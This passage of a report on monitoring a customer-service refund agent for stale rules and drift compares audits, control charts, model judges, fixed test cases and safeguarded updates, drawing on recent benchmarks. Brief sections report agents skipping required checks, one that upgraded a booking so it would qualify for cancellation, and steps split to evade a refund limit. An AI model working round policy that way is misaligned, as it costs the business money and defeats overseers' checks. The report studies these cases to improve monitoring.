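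Measuring errors directly avoids most of the problem. If the eligible share falls from 70% to 67% and the agent is unchanged, wrongful approvals rise only from 30 to 33 a week. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should respond to a rise in errors and ignore harmless changes in the inputs. In one of their tests, a program read handwritten digits that they had blurred, moved or overlaid with a zigzag. Only the moved digits consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm, although a person would probably have the least trouble with them.

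### Random audits

An audit sample is a set of past decisions that a reviewer decides again under the current policy. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 random decisions a week, which takes five hours at three minutes each.

At launch, 1.5% of all decisions are wrongful approvals, so the reviewer should find 1.5 a week on average. After the first tightening in Case A, the share is 4.35%. The number found in a week varies roughly according to the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events:

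P(x errors) = e^(−λ) λˣ / x!

If the company raises an alarm at five or more wrongful approvals in a week, it has a 44% chance of an alarm in each week after the first tightening (λ = 4.35, where λ is the expected number of wrongful approvals per week). The chance of a false alarm in an ordinary week is about 2% (λ = 1.5).

The company takes 2.3 weeks on average to catch the fault, and the stale rule costs about $5,200 in that time. It has a 90% chance of catching the fault within four weeks, before the second tightening. If it doesn't, its chance of catching the fault rises to 84% a week after that tightening. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a more general test also has a shorter expected delay when the rise in error is larger.

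The same audit detects Case B after about six weeks on average, sooner than either approval-rate chart. It is faster partly because it allows more false alarms, about one a year compared with one every seven years or more for the charts. But the reviewer also sees the wrong decisions themselves, which an approval-rate chart doesn't show.

Reviewing only approved refunds is more efficient. A sample of 100 approvals contains 2.2 wrongful ones on average at launch and 6.4 after the first tightening. An alarm set to go off at six or more wrongful approvals would do so in 62% of weeks after the tightening and, falsely, in 2.5% of weeks before it. However, this sample can't reveal wrongful refusals, so a company that sometimes loosens its rules should also review some refusals.

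The alarm level has to account for the wrongful approvals that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch only 60% of them, they should find an average of 2.6 a week after the first tightening instead of 4.35, and the chance that a week's count reaches the alarm level of five falls from 44% to 12%. Lowering the alarm level to four raises the chance of an alarm to 27%.

A single overall count can also hide an error confined to one kind of request. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a drop in quality on one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected a mild drop, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did, whether it sent 10%, 20% or 30% of items for closer scoring. If the agent became lenient only about worn shoes, as in the earlier example, a separate count for shoes would be more sensitive than the total. The company would then need stricter alarm levels, because every extra count adds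 another chance of a false alarm.

People could check a few cases while a language model cheaply marks more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a question-answering model. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a correct label and 15 marked by another model. It used the correct labels to estimate and remove the marking model's bias. The true error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the correct labels alone. With a stronger marking model, it raised the alarm at about step 450.

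These savings are useful but modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. In their test on images, a monitor without access to correct labels never raised an alarm. The next section covers how accurate a language model is as a refund auditor.

### Audits of changed-rule cases

A random audit mostly checks requests that a rule change doesn't affect. The first tightening affects only about three of every 100 decisions. That makes 60 over the week, and an agent still using the old rule grants the refund in 57 of them.

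Suppose a reviewer checks a random ten of the 60 cases each week. If the agent is still applying the stale rule, there is a more than 90% chance that nine or ten of them will be wrongful approvals. If it has adopted the new rule, the reviewer will find one wrongful approval every two weeks on average. An alarm set at three or more will therefore almost certainly detect the stale rule in the first week, with a false alarm about 1% of the time. The review takes half an hour, and the company loses at most about $2,280 before it finds the fault. It could lose less by checking the first ten cases as they arrive.

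The audit is slower when the agent applies the old rule only occasionally, perhaps because its search sometimes returns an old page. If the agent wrongly grants 30% of the changed-rule cases, a weekly sample of ten of them has a 62% chance of containing at least three wrong grants, which is enough to raise an alarm. The chance of an alarm rises to 85% after two weekly samples.

To find these cases, the company can apply both versions of the rule to its order records and select the requests where the results differ. Similarly, Devanathan and colleagues update their airline benchmark after each policy change by working out the correct result for every existing ticket again. If the order records don't contain enough information to apply a rule, a person may have to read each request.

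Case B has no changed-rule cases, so this audit can't detect it. The audit also can't detect a rule change that the returns team never reports to the reviewers. It therefore works best alongside a smaller random audit.

Combining the two requires weighting each error by the number of decisions it represents. Suppose the company reviews ten of the 60 changed-rule cases and 90 of the other 1,940 decisions, and finds nine wrongful approvals in the first group and one in the second. Each reviewed changed-rule case represents six decisions, and each of the others represents about 21.6, so the estimate is 9 × 6 + 1 × 21.6, or about 76 wrongful approvals a week. Applying the unweighted rate of ten errors in 100 to all 2,000 decisions would give 200, which is too high.

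*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a more flexible version, in which the chance of reviewing a case can change as results arrive. That chance may depend on anything known before the review, but not on the correct answer. For example, a company may review more cases about shoes after finding errors in earlier ones, but it may not add a refund to the sample because somebody already knows it was wrong.

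### Fixed test cases and stale answer keys

An audit can begin only after the agent has made some decisions, but fixed test cases, which are saved requests with expected answers, can reveal a stale rule before it costs any money. The company runs the updated agent on the cases with the test's simulated date set to the day the new rule takes effect.

Devanathan and colleagues use a simulated clock in this way for rules with a starting date. They also write pairs of tickets on either side of a limit, such as one about a flight delayed by 179 minutes and one about a flight delayed by 180. For a 14-day return window, the equivalent pair is about orders that are 14 and 15 days old.

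The test works only if somebody has updated the expected answers. Suppose the company cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, and ten of its 100 test cases are orders between 15 and 30 days old. Suppose also that the agent's only errors come from using the wrong version of the rule.

| | Old answer key | New answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the old rule | 100% | 90% |
| Agent with the new rule | 90% | 100% |

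If the answer key still uses the old 30-day window, an agent that also uses it gets a perfect score. An agent that has adopted the new rule appears broken, and an engineer who trusts the score might restore the old window to fix it.

If the company looks only at the total score, it can pass an agent that still applies the old rule, even when the answer key is current. If the tests mirror ordinary traffic, only three of the 100 are changed-rule cases, so that agent would score 97% and pass a 95% standard. The company should require the agent to pass the changed-rule cases separately, and run each one several times in case the agent applies the old rule only some of the time.

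Running the old agent against the new key is a simple way to check the key. The old agent should fail every changed-rule case. If it still scores 100%, either the answers are out of date or the test set contains no case that the change affects. Devanathan and colleagues test their scoring by altering each expected outcome in turn and confirming that the scoring program rejects the altered version. This catches a program that ignores part of the key, but it can't show that the key matches today's policy. Li warns that fixed cases marked by humans become less informative when the standard changes, until someone updates them.

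Fixed cases can also detect Case B, provided they run through the live agent's current memory and don't add to it. The old answer key is still correct because the policy hasn't changed. Suppose the company runs 200 ineligible cases every week. At launch the agent wrongly approves about ten, with a standard deviation of 3.1. On average, wrong approvals reach 20 in week 5, more than three standard deviations above the launch level. This test detects the drift sooner than the approval-rate chart because the chart also includes 1,400 eligible requests, which dilute the change. The test would miss leniency towards a kind of request that the saved cases don't include.

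### Rule checks in code

A rule check in the payment tool can stop a wrong refund before any money leaves, but like the answer key, it works only if somebody has updated it for the new rule. If the agent, the test answers and the code all use the same outdated page of rules, comparing them won't reveal the problem. An auditor who works from that page will miss it too. By the sixth month of Case A, that auditor would still find wrongful approvals in about 1.5% of decisions, when the true share is 18.6%.

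An outdated check is easier to notice when the company has loosened a rule than when it has tightened one. If the refund window grows from 14 days to 30 and the agent applies the new rule while the check still uses 14 days, the agent will promise refunds that the payment tool then rejects. Those failed payments appear in the logs and annoy customers. When the company tightens a rule, the outdated check is too generous, so no payments fail.

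A check that is kept up to date also works as a monitor, at no extra cost. If the code enforced the first tightening, an agent still following the old rule would attempt about 57 blocked payments a week, compared with about three for an agent that had adopted the new one. Counting blocked attempts would reveal the problem within a day or two, and the check would prevent losses while the company updated the agent.

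In Case B, a rule check would help only if the agent had become lenient about something the order records can settle.

### Repeated looks and false alarms

The company checks the results of the audit of 100 decisions every week. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in 52 weeks is 62%. Staff who investigate several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

Testing after every case causes far more false alarms. Li tried what he describes as the usual industry practice of running a standard statistical test at the 5% level each time a new result arrives. The aim was to detect changes in a model judge, which repeatedly scored fixed answers that people had already marked. On data with no change, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

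One solution is to check less often. If the company pools four weeks of audits, it expects six wrongful approvals in 400 decisions at launch and 17.4 after the first tightening. An alarm set at 13 or more detects the change 88% of the time, with a false alarm in 0.9% of months. Four separate weekly checks have almost the same chance of detecting the change but a 7% chance of a false alarm. But with pooling, the company always has to wait until the end of the month.

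Another solution is a test that remains valid however often the company checks the results. For the weekly audit, a simple version starts with a score of 1. Each wrongful approval multiplies the score by 0.0435 / 0.015 = 2.9, and any other decision multiplies it by 0.9565 / 0.985 = 0.971. Each factor is the probability of that result after the first tightening divided by its probability at launch. If the true share of wrongful approvals is still 1.5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the company checks it after every decision for years.

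After the first tightening, an average week multiplies the score by about six, so the score passes 20 in the second week. But an ordinary week shrinks it to about a quarter of its value, so after ten ordinary weeks it would take about nine weeks of stale decisions to reach 20. The company can avoid this delay by restarting the score at 1 whenever it changes a rule, though each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm.

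Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a more general test that doesn't need a guess about the new error rate. It signals an alarm when

lower bound on the current error > upper bound on the launch error + tolerance

The bounds allow for chance at every possible stopping time, and the tolerance is the rise the company is willing to ignore. Uncertainty about the launch error also matters. In their main simulation, 1,000 launch cases left the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error. The margin would be narrower for an error as rare as a wrongful approval. But the first tightening raises the share by only 2.85 points, so a company needs a large launch test to detect it.

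For errors that change gradually, the test uses the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance delays detection. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point and the agent runs normally for a year before the first tightening. If no further rules changed, the average wouldn't exceed 2.5% until 29 weeks after that tightening, even without any sampling error. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and signalling an alarm when any of the tests does. This detects recent changes sooner but no longer limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 steps.

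CUSUM has a similar trade-off. Its total can't fall below zero, so a run of good weeks doesn't delay detection of later bad ones, but it will eventually raise false alarms. It can also miss subtle changes. Li calibrated a close relative of CUSUM, the Page–Hinkley test, to keep false alarms low. When he replaced the model judge with a slightly more lenient version, the test detected the change in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other. His own test, which is valid at any stopping time, detected it in 97% and 83%.

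An alarm shows only that something has probably changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends reviewing the AI system, the model judge, the marking rules and the mix of cases before deciding what to do. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists human review and suspending one feature among the possible responses. A company using a refund agent could send only the doubtful kind of request to its staff and let the agent handle the rest.

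After a repair, the company may want a more sensitive chart for a while in case the repair failed. The textbook does this by starting the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero. For a shift of one standard deviation, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 periods to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 periods to 430.

### A firm with 50 requests a week

A small firm has too few decisions for most of these charts. At 50 requests a week, the standard deviation of the approval rate is 6.6 points. If the rate rose by 0.3 points a week, as in Case B, the average path would cross the ordinary chart's limit in week 66 and the CUSUM's threshold in week 26.

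Reviewing every decision helps, but it still misses the change in most weeks. The firm averages 0.75 wrongful approvals a week at launch and about 2.2 after the first tightening. An alarm set at three or more a week detects the change in 37% of weeks, with a false alarm in 4%. This is no better than the larger company's audit of one decision in 20, because detection depends on the number of decisions reviewed, not their share of the total. Schultzberg makes a similar point about live experiments on agent changes that have already passed offline tests. A team that releases many changes can get enough results to detect a problem by checking a small share of them, but a team that releases few has to check a large share.

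Changed-rule cases are again far more informative. The firm receives only one or two a week, but an agent that has adopted the new rule should approve just 5% of them. Two wrongful approvals among the first two or three cases are strong evidence that the agent is still applying the old rule, and they would typically appear within two weeks. Fixed test cases are better still, because the firm can run as many as it likes, even if it has few customers.

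The small firm would also lose less money, about $4,800 over 24 weeks from all six missed changes in Case A, compared with $191,500 for the larger company. Updating a few test answers after each rule change is probably worth the effort, but spending two and a half hours every week reviewing all 50 decisions may not be.

### The monitors compared

These figures are for the company with 2,000 requests a week. The delays are averages unless marked otherwise in the table, and Case A is the first tightening.

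| Monitor | What it catches | What it misses | Delay | Weekly reviewing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-rate chart, three standard deviations | Large or sudden changes in approvals | Case A; changes that cancel out | A: never. B: about 8 weeks (week 11 on the average path) | None |
| Approval-rate CUSUM | Small, lasting changes in approvals | Case A; changes that cancel out | A: never. B: 7 to 8 weeks (week 8 on the average path) | None |
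| CUSUM with its centre line moved for the new rule | Missed rule changes that should alter the approval rate | Rule changes that nobody reports or whose effects cancel out | A: week 3 on the average path | None, but one estimate for each rule change |
| Random audit of 100 decisions | Wrongful approvals from any cause | Errors that reviewers can't see or judge by an old rule | A: 2.3 weeks. B: about 6 weeks | 5 hours |
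| Audit of ten changed-rule cases | Stale rules | Case B; changes that nobody reports | A: first week | Half an hour |
| Fixed test cases | Stale rules; growing leniency, if run every week | Kinds of request not in the set; any stale rule that the answer key shares | A: before the rule takes effect. B: week 5 on the average path, with 200 ineligible cases | None, but new answers for each rule change |
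| Rule check in code | Breaches of rules that order records can settle | Matters of judgement; any stale rule that the code shares | None: it blocks the payment | None, but a code update for each rule change |

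## Tests of automated auditing and of controlled updates

Reviewing 100 refund decisions takes a person about five hours a week, but a model judge could read all 2,000. Whether it can replace the human auditor depends on its sensitivity, the share of wrong decisions it flags, and its specificity, the share of correct decisions it accepts. The customer-service tests of such judges use simulated customers. Only one of the update tests involves a system in live service, at a bank.

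### How often a judge agrees with a person

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance and four other regulated fields. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the agents had followed the required procedure. An expert reviewed 120 of the conversations and found 93 failures. The judge caught 83 of these, a sensitivity of 89%. It accepted 23 of the 27 conversations that the expert passed, a specificity of 85%.

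These figures are probably flattering, because the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge. Only one expert supplied the correct answers.

The same judge would be much less useful on refunds, where errors are rare and specificity therefore matters more than sensitivity. In the benchmark, 95% of its failure verdicts were right, mainly because most of the conversations were failures. The refund agent makes only 30 wrongful approvals in 2,000 decisions. A judge with these error rates would flag about 27 of them, along with 292 other decisions. Checking all 319 flags would take a person 16 hours, three times as long as the random audit.

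Running the judge several times could help. The framework by Omran and colleagues reports a violation only if three separate runs agree. If the runs made independent mistakes, the judge would catch about 21 of the 30 wrongful approvals and raise only six false alarms. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Omran and colleagues don't measure it.

### Checking old decisions against a new rule

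A company that discovers a stale rule may need to recheck its past decisions, which number 48,000 by the end of Case A. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper way to do this. One model reads each record once and writes a short factual account of what the agent did, without being given the rules that will be checked later. A second model then checks the account, instead of the full record, against each new rule.

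Their customer-service tests used 300 records from a simulated airline and shop, and 300 from a simulated phone company. A program worked out the correct answers from the logs. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, wrote the accounts and checked them. The scores below, for the airline and shop, are the chance that the checker rates a random violation as more suspicious than a random compliant record, so guessing scores 0.5.

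| Method | Rules that name the agent's tools | Same rules in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the short account | 0.938 | 0.920 |
| Same model reads the full record | 0.830 | 0.769 |
| Program lists the agent's actions | 0.963 | 0.932 |

The program had an advantage because it could read details of the agent's actions that were missing from half the records the models saw. It was no better than guessing on rules that required counting orders or adding up amounts, such as a ban on charging or refunding more than $100 in total. A larger model that reread the full records also beat the short accounts on those rules by 0.08.

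Checking seven rules with the accounts took less than half as many tokens as checking them with the full records, even counting the tokens used to write the accounts. For a single rule, rereading the full records took fewer tokens.

Most of these rules concern whether something happened, such as whether the agent cancelled a reservation. A refund auditor must also decide whether the policy allowed the refund. An account that omits the delivery date can't be used to check a 14-day return window, so the company should keep the full records too. At the phone company, the accounts often didn't record whether the customer or the agent had taken an action, which caused false alarms.

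### Correcting the judge's count

An imperfect judge can still provide a good estimate of how many decisions are wrong. The epidemiologists' correction from earlier, applied to the judge instead of the agent, gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 6% of decisions as wrongful approvals. The estimated true rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%.

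The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 2.6% if the specificity were 96% instead of 97%, and 5.1% if the specificity were 98%. To measure a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point either way, people would have to check about 1,100 correct decisions. The 27 passing conversations in the test by Yu and colleagues are consistent with a specificity from about 68% to 94%.

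A judge is more reliable for detecting a change than for measuring the error rate at a single point in time. The judge with 97% specificity would flag about 83 of the refund agent's decisions in an ordinary week and 127 after the first tightening in Case A. Chance typically moves the weekly count by about nine, so the rise would stand out in the first week, even if the company had estimated the specificity slightly wrong. This works only if the judge has the new rule and its own error rates stay the same.

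### A judge with the old policy

If nobody gives the judge the new refund policy, it will approve the agent's decisions that still follow the old one. In Case A, it would keep flagging about 83 decisions a week for six months. By the end, it would catch only about 34 of the 372 wrongful approvals each week, so its sensitivity would have fallen from 80% to 9%.

*Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's records against them. This can reveal that an agent is disobeying its instructions, but not that it is obeying outdated ones, as in Case A.

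Changing the judge can also change the results. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as the judge, the overall verdict stayed the same for 92% of 720 conversations. The average pass rate barely changed, but one agent's rose from 22% to 28%. A company that upgraded its judge could mistake such a shift for a change in its refund agent.

For these reasons, people need to keep checking the judge's verdicts against their own. The sample should include decisions that the judge accepted, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal the violations it missed. After a rule change, the company should add about ten cases that the change affects, each decided by a person under the new policy, because a judge still using the old policy would get nearly all of them wrong.

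The judge should also use the order data instead of the agent's closing message, which was unreliable in the handbook experiments by Panavas and colleagues.

### Correct outcomes without the required checks

An agent can reach the correct outcome without checking whether the policy allows it. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the final database is the same as if the agent had checked, so a test that examines only the outcome passes the agent either way.

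To find near-misses, the researchers turned the written policy into code that checks each action. Whenever an agent changed a record, they ran this code, noted what information the code needed, and searched the agent's earlier lookups for it. If that information was missing but the outcome was correct, they counted a near-miss. Across six models, near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed a record.

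One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label, though only about 28 of these runs were near-misses. Code written by GPT-5.1 Codex also found every near-miss, but around 60% of the runs it flagged were false alarms. A company that generates such checks automatically should therefore test them against human labels before relying on them.

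Yu and colleagues found a much larger gap between outcomes and procedure. Their seven models reached the correct outcome in 69% of 840 runs, but both reached it and followed the required procedure in only 14%. For example, an agent might file a customer's bank dispute correctly but never mention that the bank needs written confirmation. The model judge's verdict is the only evidence for most of the procedural failures, and the pass rate depends on what the checklist includes. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, its pass rate was 0.8% with the checks that penalise doing so and 18.3% without them.

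An agent that skips a check can still pay the correct refund, but it depends on customers being honest. Suppose the refund agent accepts any order date a customer gives without looking it up. If 40 ineligible customers a week learn to give a later date, the agent will wrongly approve about 38 more refunds. An audit of outcomes would find the problem only after the company had started losing money, while a search for missing lookups could find it beforehand.

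An agent can also get around a policy by changing the facts of a case. *Soteria* (2026) describes a test run in which a customer asked to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled both. The policy doesn't permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave full credit because the cancellations matched its expected outcome.

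Checking each action separately isn't enough either. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes cases where every step passes its own check but the steps together break the policy, for instance because several amounts add up to more than a limit. If refunds above $100 need human approval, an agent could pay two $60 refunds on one order without approval.

### Updates tested before release at a bank

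After an audit finds a wrong rule, someone still has to correct the agent without breaking its other decisions. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this at the bank BMO. The agent there audits the pay slips, tax forms and financial statements that people submit with mortgage applications. It follows more than 100 written procedures, which a model originally derived from 78 policy documents.

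ESCROW turns reviewers' corrections, policy amendments and records of failures into test cases. Several copies of a model each study a different batch of failures and propose changes to the procedures. The system discards changes that too few copies proposed, and a model combines the rest into a revised set of procedures. The bank uses a revision only after it passes tests, and each change is readable text that a compliance officer can review.

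The main test is a guard against making any category of case worse. For every category c, the new version must satisfy

new pass rate in c ≥ (1 − ε) × starting pass rate in c

The researchers set ε at 5%. If the starting version passed 60 of 70 cases in a category, the new one must pass at least 57, however much it improves in other categories.

The test compared ESCROW with other methods on 210 real cases from the bank that none of the methods had used for updates. The table shows the share of cases each method solved in at least one of three attempts.

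| Procedures | Routine cases | Answers without evidence | Cases the policy doesn't cover | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model from the policies | 66% | 4% | 0% | 23% |
| Edited by human experts | 71% | 66% | 43% | 60% |
| Updated by AutoSkill, an earlier method | 79% | 80% | 54% | 71% |
| Updated by ESCROW | 86% | 91% | 63% | 80% |

The column "answers without evidence" covers cases in which the agent gave answers that the documents didn't support. The experts edited the procedures without repeatedly testing their changes, so the comparison may show the value of testing more than any advantage of models over people. A live agent also gets only one attempt at each case.

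In a smaller run, the guard rejected four of nine revisions. Each of the four was more accurate and cheaper overall than a version the system had kept, but did too much worse in one category. A refund company could face the same choice if an update improved decisions on damaged goods but worsened those on late returns. The best version's overall accuracy was 76% with the guard and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

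Repeated updates can also undo earlier repairs. Shu and colleagues ran four rounds of updates, each using 15 days of the bank's past cases. ESCROW normally keeps the cases it has solved and tests new versions on a sample of them, which held the pass rate on earlier cases near 84%. When this safeguard was removed, the rate fell from 86% to 70% by the fourth round.

The agent is in live service, and the bank uses the updated procedures. But all these scores come from saved cases run in a test environment, so they don't measure how much the bank's live decisions improved.

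The guard also depends on a current answer key. If the saved cases still have their old answers after a rule change, the guard can reject a correct update.

### Corrections that an expert approves

Omran and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and correct its decisions afterwards. An expert reviews a case and describes the mistake in ordinary language. A model turns the description into a correction rule with exact conditions, such as a supplier's name and a range of amounts. A program checks that the rule applies to the original case and searches a sample for other cases the rule would affect by accident. If it finds any, the model narrows the conditions, up to three times. The rule takes effect only after the expert approves it.

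For refunds, the correction would have to come between the agent's decision and the payment, because money is hard to recover once it has been paid. Correction rules can also become outdated. The framework lets experts disable a rule but doesn't yet prompt them to review old ones.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the bank. Omran and colleagues provide a working demonstration for invoices but report no accuracy figures or results from live service.

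### When the written policy is incomplete

Sometimes an agent follows the written policy and still does something the business doesn't want. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that lets customers exchange an item for a different version of the same product. Read literally, the rule prevents a customer with a broken chair from getting an identical replacement. A model judge with the same written policy would mark the agent's refusal as correct.

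In their benchmark, a tester tells the agent whether it handled a task correctly and explains what it should have done. A second model uses this feedback to revise the agent's notes about the policy. The researchers then test the agent on variations of the same problem. With Gemini 3 Pro and the airline policy, the success rate rose from 1% to 74%. It reached 31% when the tester gave a pass or fail without an explanation, and 90% when a person added the missing clarification to the policy text.

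One update also caused a new error. The airline's written policy allowed refunds under travel insurance only for health or weather reasons, but the benchmark also required the agent to accept other unforeseen reasons. After feedback on one case, the agent interpreted the insurance exception too broadly and later cancelled a booking that didn't qualify. Feedback on that mistake led to a narrower rule. A deployed refund agent might not get the second correction, because customers don't complain about wrongful approvals.

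Which answers were right is also debatable. Choi and colleagues used tasks where the benchmark's expected answers contradicted its written policy, and assumed the expected answers were what the business wanted. Others treat such contradictions as mistakes in the benchmark, and Rabinovich and colleagues used a corrected version. A company has the same problem if staff feedback contradicts its refund policy. Unless someone updates the written policy, an auditor can't tell an agent that has learned a legitimate exception from one that has drifted.

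### How often to update

Frequent updates replace stale rules sooner, but every update can break decisions that used to be right. *Agenra* (2026), a study of rules that limit what agents may do, made 67 systematic alterations to a policy. Of these, 22 blocked legitimate uses, five allowed too much and two did both. The edits were artificial, but the results suggest that careless changes may cause wrongful refusals more often than wrongful approvals.

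Automatically converting a policy into code carries a similar risk. *NOMOS* (2026) extracted 69 candidate rules from an airline's policy and 46 from a shop's. After its checks, 8 airline rules and 4 shop rules remained. Without the checks, most of the rules it released would have been defective.

In Case A of the running example, each missed change causes 57 extra wrongful approvals a week. Suppose the company updates the agent either immediately after each of the six monthly changes or only after every third change. Suppose also that each update makes 1% of all decisions wrong, or 20 a week, and that the new errors don't overlap. The table gives the extra wrong decisions over 24 weeks under each schedule, counting wrongful approvals and refusals equally.

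| Updates | Company repairs each fault after four weeks | Company never finds the faults |
|---|---|---|
| After every change | 480 | 1,680 |
| After every third change | 1,528 | 1,768 |

Waiting leaves stale rules in place long enough to cause 1,368 wrongful approvals. Prompt updates are much better if the company finds and repairs the faults that its updates introduce, but if it never finds them, the faults accumulate and cancel nearly all of the advantage. The calculation assumes that an update covering three changes breaks no more decisions than one covering a single change. Larger updates probably break more, which would favour prompt updates.

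An update that doesn't respond to a rule change or a known error is harder to justify. For instance, shortening the agent's replies doesn't remove any outdated rules, but it can still make the agent get decisions wrong that it used to get right.
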